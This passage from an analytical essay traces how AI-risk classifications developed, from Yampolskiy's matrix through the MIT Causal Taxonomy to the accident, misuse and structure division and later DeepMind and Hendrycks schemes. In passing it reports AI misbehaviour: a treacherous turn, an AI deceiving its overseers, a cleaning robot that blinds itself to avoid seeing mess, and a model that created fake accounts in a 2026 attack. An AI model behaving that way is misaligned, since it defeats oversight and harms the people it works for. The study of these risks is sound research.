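The MIT inventory can be used to measure some of the gaps. Slattery and colleagues divide harms into 24 subdomains and record which ones each document covers. They found 4 of them, or 17 percent, in Yampolskiy's paper: attacks on AI systems, fraud and manipulation, AI that pursues its own goals, and AI that is not capable or reliable enough. The median document covers 8. Five subdomains appear in more than half of the documents, but only one of those, the lack of capability or reliability, is among Yampolskiy's 4.

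The score is somewhat harsh. The paper's main examples in cell a are robot soldiers and cyber weapons, yet it gets no credit for weapons and cyberattacks. It also gets none for risks from groups of AIs, despite the remark in cell h. It mentions unemployment too, and includes invasion of privacy in a list of crimes that software could commit. Counting these four would double its score to 8, the same as the median, but reading the other documents as generously would raise the median too.

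The comparison is also imperfect because Yampolskiy's matrix sorts causes, while the subdomains are types of harm. A hiring program that discriminates against women could go in cell c as a design mistake, but someone who used the matrix as a checklist would find nothing there about discrimination, which Slattery and colleagues found in 63 percent of documents. Yampolskiy knew of the problem, since his 2016 timeline with Spellchecker included the software that labelled Black people as gorillas.

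Misinformation is also missing from Yampolskiy's classification. He considered people who lie to an AI to make it dangerous and criminals who use machines to deceive, but not ordinary systems that mislead their users by mistake, as chatbots often do. His environmental fear was that a self-improving AI might consume resources on which all life depends. The present concern, about the electricity, water and metals that data centres need, is more modest and more immediate.

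These omissions were avoidable in 2016. Slattery and colleagues count 10 subdomains, including privacy and the welfare of AI systems, in a 2016 paper by Meek and colleagues. A 2018 Allianz report covers 7. The early writers left out many everyday harms mainly because they were interested in catastrophes. Sotala, like Turchin and Denkenberger, set thresholds that would have excluded most cases of discrimination even if these writers had thought of them.

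The neglect of failures inside organisations is harder to excuse, because these can contribute to a catastrophe. Both of AISI's tests involved decisions or mistakes by the testers. In July 2026 they had left internet access on, and on Zero Energy a setup error helped the model. The matrix has designers, attackers and users, but no obvious place for an institute that tests someone else's AI. Turchin and Denkenberger's column for human error comes closest, though it would not distinguish one careless employee from a bad procedure that everyone followed.

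The early writers also gave little thought to general-purpose models that companies offer to the public. Yampolskiy did predict off-the-shelf AI with a "just add goals" design, which would make it easier for people to give an AI harmful orders. This fairly describes how people now misuse chatbots and agents, but he gave it only one sentence, in cell b, and did not work out what it would mean for the rest of the matrix. A company can release a model, change its safeguards and release it again, while its customers connect it to tools that the company has never seen. This makes it hard to separate the periods before and after deployment, even for a system that never modifies itself.

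## Who uses the early classifications today?

Yampolskiy's matrix is the only early classification that a large modern one builds on. Slattery and colleagues used it as the starting point for the MIT inventory's Causal Taxonomy, which sorts risks by who or what causes them, whether the outcome was intended, and when it occurs. The other early schemes now appear mainly in literature reviews, and official reports use different categories.

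### From the matrix to the Causal Taxonomy

Slattery and colleagues used best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers choose the published framework that best suits their purpose and try to sort all their material with it. They then look for themes in whatever doesn't fit, revise the framework to include them, and repeat until the categories are stable. This is faster than building a scheme from nothing, but the starting framework affects what the researchers notice.

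They chose the matrix because it was simple, comprehensive, well enough defined, and highly cited. It was less well defined than this suggests, since they had to define "deployment" themselves. Their database search had missed the paper, and they found it only by following citations. A different starting point would probably have produced a different taxonomy. Critch and Russell's scheme, which was also in the collection, might have given more prominence to harms with no single culprit.

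Before coding anything, Slattery and colleagues split Yampolskiy's four causes into two questions: whether the cause lay inside or outside the AI, and whether anyone intended the result. With options for mixed and unclear cases, this gave 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 possible combinations, ten times as many as in Yampolskiy's matrix. They then revised the scheme in three rounds.

1. Three of the authors coded a set of risks and found "cause" too broad, because it seemed to include intent and timing as well. They replaced it with "actor", which could be a human or an AI.
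2. Two authors coded more risks and found that most fitted one of two main options in each dimension. They merged the remaining options into "other", which reduced the number of places to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.
3. Four experts and potential users reviewed the result. One objected that "actor" confused agents with tools, since people use guns to kill but guns are not actors. The authors changed the word to "entity" and made the definitions of intent less circular.

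In the final version, a risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if the outcome is unexpected. Deployment begins when end users, not just developers, are using the product. The table applies these definitions to some of Yampolskiy's examples.

| Example | Yampolskiy's matrix | Causal Taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| An AI makes a treacherous turn | Cell h | AI, intentional, post-deployment |
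| Watson swears after learning from bad data | Cell h | AI, unintentional, post-deployment |
| A cosmic ray flips a bit | Cell f | Other, unintentional, post-deployment |
| Activists free an AI from a laboratory | Cell b | Human, intentional, pre-deployment |
| Employers replace staff with reliable software | No cell | Human, intentional, post-deployment |

The new scheme separates the treacherous turn and Watson, which the matrix grouped together. It also gives timing the same meaning for a self-improving AI as for any other system, and it covers unemployment.

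But the last example shows that "intentional" covers more than malice. An employer who automates jobs expects some people to lose their work, even if the only aim is to save money. The scheme so puts that employer in the same category as a criminal who uses a chatbot for fraud, although a law against fraud would do nothing about unemployment.

The taxonomy also does little to correct the matrix's tendency to hide human responsibility. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source described it, so they could attribute a biased result to the AI because of a phrase such as "the model generates", even if the source ultimately blamed the model's developers. They warn that many risks described as coming from AI can be reduced only if people act differently.

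### Misuse, accident and "other"

In the 2025 version, Slattery and colleagues coded 1,390 of 1,612 risks by cause. The most common combination was a deliberate human act after deployment, at 18 percent. An unintended act by an AI after deployment came second, at 15 percent, and no other combination reached 10 percent.

These two combinations look like misuse and accident, but accident risk is much broader than the second combination. It also includes the results of human mistakes and most cases in which an AI deliberately works against people. The next table adds up the published figures for all three timings. The totals fall slightly short of 100 percent because the source omits combinations below 2 percent.

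| Entity | Intentional | Unintentional | Other intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| AI | 8% | 21% | 11% |
| Other | 2% | 4% | 11% |

Counted this way, misuse makes up at most about 23 percent of the risks and accidents about 40 percent (11 + 8 + 21). Deliberate human acts come first in the original ranking only because the taxonomy divides accidents among more combinations. The comparison is rough because some intentional acts by AI may come from systems that people designed to deceive.

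Neither ranking shows whether misuse or accidents do more damage. The figures are counts of list entries, so a document that names ten kinds of fraud counts ten times as much as one that names fraud once. They cannot confirm or refute Yampolskiy's claim that deliberate harm is the most important problem.

Structural risk does not have its own combination of categories. In a race between companies, each may deliberately hurry without expecting a disaster, so a coder could reasonably choose "intentional", "unintentional" or "other". The inventory's separate scheme of harms has a category for competition between developers, but only about 1 percent of the risks fall into it.

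Only about half of the coded risks have a definite answer in all three dimensions. The rest are coded "other" in at least one, some because their descriptions are vague and some because they have several well-understood causes. For the fraudster's chatbot that should have refused, the entity is human, but the intent and timing are "other" because the company's mistake and the fraudster's plan differ on both. A risk whose source gave no details of intent or timing would get the same code.

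The journal version (March 2026) changes the meaning of "other" for entities. Slattery and colleagues now define it first as risk that arises from interaction between humans and AI, and second as risk with an ambiguous or unspecified cause. The share of risks in this category barely changed, from 20 to 21 percent, and they say their sources rarely discussed such interaction explicitly, so most of the category probably still consists of unclear cases. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the project's public page, keeps the older definition.

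### The taxonomy applied to real incidents

The AI Incident Database has automatically classified 988 reported incidents using the Causal Taxonomy. "Other" drops to about 1 percent in each dimension. This may be because reports of real events usually describe who did what, while lists of possible risks may not. An automatic classifier might also assign a definite category where a careful person would hesitate.

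About 97 percent of the incidents occurred after deployment, so the timing dimension does little to distinguish them. This is partly unavoidable, because a system usually has to be in use before it can harm anyone. A more useful dimension might record when someone could have prevented the harm, which would often be during design.

The database's figures on intent are also puzzling. It classes 416 incidents as intentional but attributes only 281 to humans and 8 to "other". Even if all 289 of those were intentional, that leaves 127 intentional incidents attributed to AI. Few of these are likely to involve an AI with a harmful plan of its own. The broad definition of "intentional" may explain some of them, and the classifier may have named the AI as the cause when a person was using it as a tool.

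A project outside MIT also uses the taxonomy. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026) presents a database of AI risks in India that uses the MIT inventory as a template and likewise sorts risks by entity, intent and timing. The researchers adapted the inventory because it draws mainly on Western sources and commercial systems, and they added risks such as caste bias. The first version covers education and lending.

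Unlike the matrix, ASTRA counts something as a safety risk only if a new version of the AI could reduce it. Malicious deepfakes count, because better safeguards could have prevented them, but autonomous weapons used as intended in war do not. Although ASTRA inherited Yampolskiy's dimensions, it therefore excludes robot soldiers, one of his main examples of dangerous AI. The rule does make clear who should act, because developers could reduce every risk in the database.

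### Citations and missing papers

Citation counts suggest that Yampolskiy's paper is still known but has gained citations more slowly than newer work. It had 116 citations when Slattery and colleagues chose it, the fifth most of any paper they had identified. By 26 March 2025, they found 138 on Google Scholar, which put it 17th. Fourteen of the 16 papers above it had been in the original collection, so at least ten of those had overtaken it.

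| Paper | Citations, 26 March 2025 | Citations per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Ethical and social risks of harm from language models* (2021) | 1,106 | 277 |
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) | 225 | 113 |
| *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) | 164 | 23 |
| Yampolskiy's taxonomy (2016) | 138 | 15 |

Yampolskiy's paper had the lowest annual citation rate among the 20 most cited papers in the collection. A citation also doesn't show that anyone used the matrix, since many papers cite a work only to mention that it exists. The MIT inventory is much stronger evidence of influence than the 138 citations, because its authors tried to sort hundreds of risks with the matrix and changed it where it failed.

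Sotala, Turchin and Denkenberger, and Barrett and Baum are not among the 65 documents in the 2025 version, or among the nine that the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) added to bring the total to 74. The inventory therefore includes only one of the main early schemes for sorting routes to an AI catastrophe.

Their absence is only weak evidence that reviewers thought them poor. Slattery and colleagues excluded book chapters, which ruled out Sotala's 2019 work. The search required the word "framework", "review" or a form of "taxonomy" in a paper's title, abstract or keywords. Turchin and Denkenberger called theirs a "classification", and Barrett and Baum called theirs a "model", so the search could easily have missed both. Experts could still have recommended them, and Slattery and colleagues received 122 recommendations between May 2024 and December 2025.

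### Later work by AI safety researchers

One of the nine newer documents does discuss the missing papers. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reviews the schemes of Yampolskiy, Turchin and Denkenberger, and Barrett and Baum, though not Sotala's. Chin then describes six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions:

- **Intent:** whether the harm is intentional.
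- **Competency:** whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful.
- **Entity:** whether humans, AI or both cause it.
- **Polarity:** whether one agent or several are involved.
- **Linearity:** whether causes follow one another simply or interact through feedback.
- **Reach:** whether the harm spreads to people outside the activity.
- **Order:** whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one.

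Chin's seven dimensions draw on the early schemes to a limited extent. Intent and entity resemble parts of Yampolskiy's matrix, although Chin also draws on more recent work that uses them. For competency, Chin cites the timeline of failures by Yampolskiy and Spellchecker. None of the dimensions records timing, which formed the rows of Yampolskiy's matrix, or the AI's level of power, which formed the rows of Turchin and Denkenberger's grid.

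Chin improves on the matrix by attaching remedies to many of the categories, such as companies checking who their customers are when harm is intentional, or investigators studying the causes of past failures when it is unintentional. Chin also traces each risk from a hazard through an event to its consequences. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous knowledge, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. This sequence resembles one branch of Barrett and Baum's fault tree, but without logic gates or probabilities.

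More dimensions also create more opportunities for doubtful classifications. Chin classifies the reach of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as "internalized", meaning the harm falls mainly on those directly involved. A pandemic started by a terrorist would mostly kill people with no connection to the attack, so the opposite label seems to fit better.

Other safety researchers keep the early vocabulary but use broader categories. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and discusses Bostrom's treacherous turn under misalignment. It treats accidents separately, alongside race dynamics and indifference. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes harm driven by AI, harm by people whom AI makes more capable, and harm from interactions between people, institutions and technology. These categories are close to accident,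 misuse and structure, though the paper describes them as overlapping and incomplete.

### Categories in official reports

Official documents show little direct influence from the early classifications. The table lists the categories in a British government paper, two Chinese frameworks and two international documents, as Chin and the MIT AI Risk Repository summarise them. In the International AI Safety Report, independent experts review the evidence, and the EU code of practice helps makers of general-purpose AI comply with European law.

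| Document | Main categories |
|---|---|
| British paper on frontier AI (2023) | Societal harms; misuse; loss of control |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework (September 2024) | Risks inherent in the technology; risks in its applications |
| International AI Safety Report (January 2025) | Malicious use; malfunctions; systemic risks |
| EU code of practice, third draft (March 2025) | CBRN risks; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
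| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI framework (2025) | Misuse; loss of control; accident; systemic risks |

The International AI Safety Report comes closest to the three-way split, with malfunctions in place of accidents and systemic risks in place of structural ones. None of the documents uses the AI's stage of development or when it became dangerous as a main category.

The EU draft instead resembles part of Sotala's table, with a category for each of Sotala's main crucial capabilities: biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. The similarity is probably not due to direct borrowing, since AI companies were already testing their models for several such abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had also identified CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour as areas of consensus.

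Sorting by ability is useful to a regulator because it can be done before anyone has caused harm. The EU draft's cyber offence category covers GPT-6.2 Astra's break-in at the simulated company network, which did not fit into the matrix or the three-way split. A regulator could ask for safeguards before such a model is released.

Yampolskiy's matrix might still reach policy through the MIT inventory. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the inventory to write codes of practice and make vague legal references to "risk" more precise. So far, the influence of policy work on the inventory is clearer, because the inventory's sources include the 2025 International AI Safety Report and China's 2024 framework. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also maps laws and other governance documents against its risk categories. This can help researchers find gaps in the law, but it doesn't show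 that legislators used the categories to write the laws.

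## Why did accident, misuse and structure become the common division?

Misuse and accident were already a familiar pair when Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structure in 2019. Any explanation of the three-way split therefore has to cover both why the pair spread between about 2015 and 2018 and why people later accepted a third category.

### Misuse, accidents and "other risks"

The funder Open Philanthropy paired misuse with accidents early on. Its 2015 study of whether to support work on AI, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, warned of "intentional misuse or catastrophic accidents" and noted that AI might also destabilise nuclear deterrence. Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to the funder, thought this last risk might be one of the most serious and least studied.

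In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, used the pair as headings in a post with the same main title. His "misuse risks" covered authoritarians or terrorists who gain powerful technology through AI, and his "accident risks" covered AIs that pursue badly specified goals or fail to notice that their circumstances have changed. He put everything else, mainly unemployment and inequality, under "other risks". He expected to give these less attention because they would probably develop gradually, do less extreme damage and already have more people working on them. He discussed races between developers under accidents, as a reason institutions might take too few precautions.

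A month later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defined an "accident" as unintended, harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It sorted accidents by where the design went wrong, using an imaginary cleaning robot as its example. If the robot's objective is wrong, it may knock over a vase to clean faster, or switch off its vision so that it sees no mess. If checking with people often is impractical, it may throw away somebody's phone. While learning, it may put a wet mop in an electrical socket, or bring habits learned in an office to a factory where they are dangerous. Karnofsky (2016) welcomed the paper and disclosed that four of its six authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy, so the funder and the researchers had not arrived at the word independently.

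In 2017 some people concerned about AI safety wanted to tell policymakers about "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk", because "AI risk" made many listeners think of science fiction. The new term covered both a racist algorithm and a superintelligence with a badly designed goal, so a sceptic could agree about the small accidents and dispute only the large ones. Critics replied that "accident" suggests a single mishap, such as a robot bumping into something, whereas they feared AI whose normal operation would be destructive.

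The vocabulary was not yet settled. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk about Open Philanthropy's work, distinguished "strategic risks", which depend on how powerful actors respond to AI, from "misalignment risks", which depend on whether AI reliably does what people want. Lantz (2017), in *Killer Robots and the Many Ways in Which AI Could Go Wrong*, kept Karnofsky's headings but called "other risks" a dumping ground and suggested "human response risks" instead. Open Philanthropy came to use the term "harmful societal effects".

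*Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of slides by Dafoe from 2017 or soon after, lists six extreme challenges: job losses, monopolies, surveillance, nuclear stability, military advantage and "Accident/Emergent/Other Risks". Dafoe put accidents in the leftover category, where Karnofsky put the social effects of AI.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) then covered misuse in detail in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Their report grew out of an Oxford workshop on "bad actor" risks, and it sorted attacks by whether they threatened digital, physical or political security. They did not cover unintended harm, which they left to AI safety researchers. They also excluded "system-level threats", which they called urgent but beyond the report's scope. These threats arise when actors without malicious aims interact, as in a race to the bottom on safety, or a conflict that escalates because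 autonomous weapons act so fast.

That exclusion is a fairly good description of structural risk, a term that became common a year later. Dafoe and Yampolskiy were both among the report's 26 authors, though the report did not use the matrix Yampolskiy had invented.

### What Zwetsloot and Dafoe added

In February 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe described dividing AI risks into misuse and accident as "a prevailing approach in the field". They objected that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, where somebody misuses a system or the system behaves in unintended ways, and that policymakers therefore concentrate on that step, for example by punishing the culprit or writing ethical guidelines for engineers. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off.

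Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example was the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced states to either mobilise quickly and completely or not mobilise at all, which helped turn largely defensive decisions into an enormous war. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. They acknowledged that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

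They described how AI and the situations in which people make decisions can influence each other. AI can change the situation, as in their example of nuclear deterrence. Similarly, if AI helped hackers more than defenders, states would have more reason to break into one another's networks before a crisis. The situation can also shape how people build and use AI. For example, Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would probably adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and the speed of those weapons put it at a disadvantage.

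Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of this second direction was the Uber crash of 2018. Turchin and Denkenberger had blamed human error and recommended better software for recognising pedestrians. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit. If this account is right, better recognition software would not have solved the main problem.

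These examples show that the older division into accident and misuse missed something, but they don't show how much it missed. The nuclear case was hypothetical, and the Uber crash was also an accident in the ordinary sense.

### Why did the division spread?

There seems to be no survey of why officials and researchers chose these categories. Most of the direct evidence is about what the writers wanted and who supported them, so claims about their readers are inferences.

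The simplest explanation, which is entirely inference, is that three categories are easier to remember than Yampolskiy's 8 cells or Turchin and Denkenberger's 80. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Torres's division into error and terror and Dewey's division each had only two categories, and neither became the common one.

There is better evidence that the writers wanted to avoid depending on superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues said that discussing accidents did not require extreme scenarios, which could make the discussion needlessly speculative. Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not mention superintelligence at all. This plausibly attracted readers, though that is unproven. An official worried about faked videos could use the split without an opinion on takeoff, whereas Barrett and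 Baum's fault tree is of little use to anyone who rejects the idea of superintelligence.

The categories also match existing professions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that people concerned with misuse look to experts in fields such as biotechnology, where the same knowledge can heal or harm, while people concerned with accidents look to machine learning scientists and engineers. They wanted social scientists and historians to join these experts, and their examples of successful cooperation were treaties, which diplomats negotiate. So they deliberately connected risks with professions. It is again an inference that security officials, engineers and diplomats adopted the split because they recognised their own work in it. Yampolskiy's "environment" column, which includes alien signals and cosmic rays, does not match any profession as naturally.

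The place of publication probably helped too. An article in *Lawfare*, an online publication on national security and law, was more likely to reach officials than a workshop paper in Phoenix or a chapter in an edited book. The article also reached readers through AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course for newcomers to the field, according to a commenter on a 2023 post by the AI researcher David Krueger. The commenter recalled learning the term "structural risk" from the article, which is direct evidence of its influence, though from only one reader. Publication in *Lawfare* cannot explain the success of misuse and accident, which had spread before the article appeared.

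The division had well-documented institutional backing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thanked OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for their support. Dafoe directed the institute's Center for the Governance of AI, whose website lists their article among its research. Open Philanthropy offered money for work on accidents, which gave applicants a reason to use the word. But Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came from the same institute, and policy papers did not adopt its three kinds of malignant failure as headings.

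Finally, the article appeared when governments wanted advice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe counted nearly 20 national AI plans and dozens of hearings, and the American Congress had just created a national security commission on AI. Yampolskiy had published too early to benefit from this demand, as had Barrett and Baum, but Turchin and Denkenberger's grid came out in May 2018, which was not too early.

Each of these advantages also belonged to at least one scheme that did not become standard. Torres's scheme was short, Bostrom's came from Oxford, and Turchin and Denkenberger's was well timed. The accident, misuse and structure split most likely became standard because it had all three advantages and officials could use it without first accepting a theory about superintelligence.

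### Were the earlier schemes simply worse?

Perhaps the earlier schemes lost because they were worse. The four tests of a classification support this only in part.

The split separates its categories no better than earlier classifications did, since the Uber crash fits both the accident and structure categories. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that its very similar categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

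The accident, misuse and structure division covers more than the matrix does. Three of the five later cases discussed above fit clearly into it, compared with one for the matrix, and it has room for unemployment and arms races. But Turchin and Denkenberger's column for many agents covers much of the same ground, so coverage does not explain why their grid did not become the common division.

Whether two people would sort a case alike is unknown for both the split and the matrix. A simple count of agreements would flatter the split, because people who guess agree more often when there are fewer categories. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

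κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

where *p* is the share of cases on which two people agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose they agree on 60 percent of cases and use every category equally often. With three categories, *c* is 1/3 and κ is 0.40. With eight, *c* is 1/8 and κ is 0.54. The same raw agreement would therefore be a better result for the matrix.

The last test is whether a category identifies someone who can act. On this test, the split does better than the matrix but not better than the fault tree, which Barrett and Baum used to show what each of five interventions might prevent. The split's weak point is structural risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, sets structural risks aside because they often need new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot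 easily supply.

The hypothesis also depends on somebody having compared the classifications. Zwetsloot and Dafoe named none of the earlier schemes, although Dafoe and Yampolskiy had attended the same Oxford workshop. Most officials who adopted the split had probably never seen the alternatives, so its success is weak evidence that it was better.

### Is "accident" the right word?

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argues that most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. Krueger expects developers to release dangerous systems recklessly, accepting some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit. Calling the result an accident makes it sound unforeseeable and excuses the developers, while calling it misuse suggests a villain who wanted to destroy the world.

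Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that people describe the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought the word "structural" was the one that suggested nobody in particular had done wrong. Krueger thought this was a good point, but worried that people would conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives to be less careful.

Another researcher, Steven Byrnes, wanted a word for an AI that kills everyone against its makers' wishes, because newcomers often assume that the danger comes from someone who intends it. But he agreed that accident and misuse are a poor way to divide existential risk. If two countries' AIs fought a war exactly as ordered and everyone died in the crossfire, that would not be an accident, and it might not be misuse either.

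Shah was right about ordinary English. As Byrnes noted, the American commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station assigned plenty of blame. But the word can still mislead. In October 2026 *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explained that "accidental" harm need not be random or involve a malfunction.

A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post that Clarke wrote with Jess Whittlestone, offers a finer scale taken from law:

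- **Intent:** the person wants the harm.
- **Oblique intent:** the harm is a known side effect.
- **Recklessness:** the person knows that harm might follow.
- **Negligence:** the person should have known.
- **Accident:** nobody could have expected the person to know.

If Uber's engineers realised that turning off the brake might kill someone, they were reckless. The two-part division has no name for recklessness or anything else between accident and misuse, which is where Krueger expects most of the danger. But a scale from accident to misuse measures blame, and the person most to blame is not always the one best able to prevent another disaster.

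The post itself questioned whether structure is a category. Clarke and Whittlestone treated it as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse. On this view it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had also written mainly of a "structural perspective", so listing structure as a third kind of risk changes the idea somewhat.

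Clarke later doubted even the compromise of sorting each risk by its main cause. Harm can result from bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often from all of them together, so it is unclear what it would mean for a risk to be "mostly" due to one. If a disaster requires a malicious user, a faulty safeguard and a weak regulator, and the three are independent, they sit below an AND gate. Their probabilities are multiplied, so there is no mathematical reason to call one of them the main cause. It is more useful to ask which would be easiest to reduce.

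### Dividing the field again

The split also dropped distinctions that the early writers had thought important. It does not separate risks by when they arise, so an insider who sabotages a model before release and a customer who abuses it afterwards both count as misuse, although a company would stop the insider by securing its laboratory and the customer by monitoring its users. It also does not separate risks by how capable the AI is, so "accident" covers both the digital assistant that called its user Ambulance and a superintelligence that makes a treacherous turn, even though ordinary testing would help much more with the assistant.

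Later writers mostly addressed a different problem, which was that "accident" covered too much. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) used four categories: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Shah and colleagues used misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The table shows roughly how these correspond.

| Three-way split | Hendrycks and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
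|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious use | Misuse |
| Accident | Organisational risks; rogue AIs | Mistakes; misalignment |
| Structure | AI race | Structural risks |

Both groups divided accidents into two categories, but they chose different categories. Hendrycks and colleagues separated failures of the organisations that build and run AI from the difficulty of controlling the AI itself. Their examples of organisational risk were Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and their remedies included audits and a stronger safety culture. The organisational category covers the setup errors and careless decisions that the early schemes neglected. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) similarly compared three of the 2016 paper's problems with real cases to find what a technical account of accidents leaves out.

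Shah and colleagues asked instead whether the AI knows that it is causing harm its developer did not intend. If an AI burns out a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance, it has made a mistake, and ordinary safety engineering should help. An AI that knowingly gives its overseers a wrong answer is misaligned, and its developers have to treat it as an adversary. In the July 2026 attack on a real software project, a model created fake accounts, which is awkward to call an accident. This distinction suits that case better, but it would be hard to apply because the model gave conflicting signs of whether it knew its targets were real.

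Hendrycks and colleagues also brought back the four columns of Yampolskiy's matrix, but not its rows for timing. They cited his taxonomy and described their own four categories as intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal causes. The environment now meant competition between companies and states instead of cosmic rays. The DeepMind paper brought back capability only to limit its scope. It covers AI that matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves new dangers from superintelligence for later.

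Neither group claimed that its divisions were clean. Shah and colleagues wrote that their list was "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and leave gaps. They grouped risks that call for similar remedies, and would combine remedies for mixed cases. Hendrycks and colleagues described how a race might lead a company to spend less on security, so that someone steals its model and uses it for an attack. This sequence involves three of their four categories, and action at any of those three points might stop it.

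Reducing one category of risk can also increase another. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argued that an AGI that reliably does what people want is less likely to act against them but more useful to someone who wants to cause a catastrophe. They thought alignment methods could avoid this trade-off in principle, but that many current methods plausibly increase the risk of misuse.
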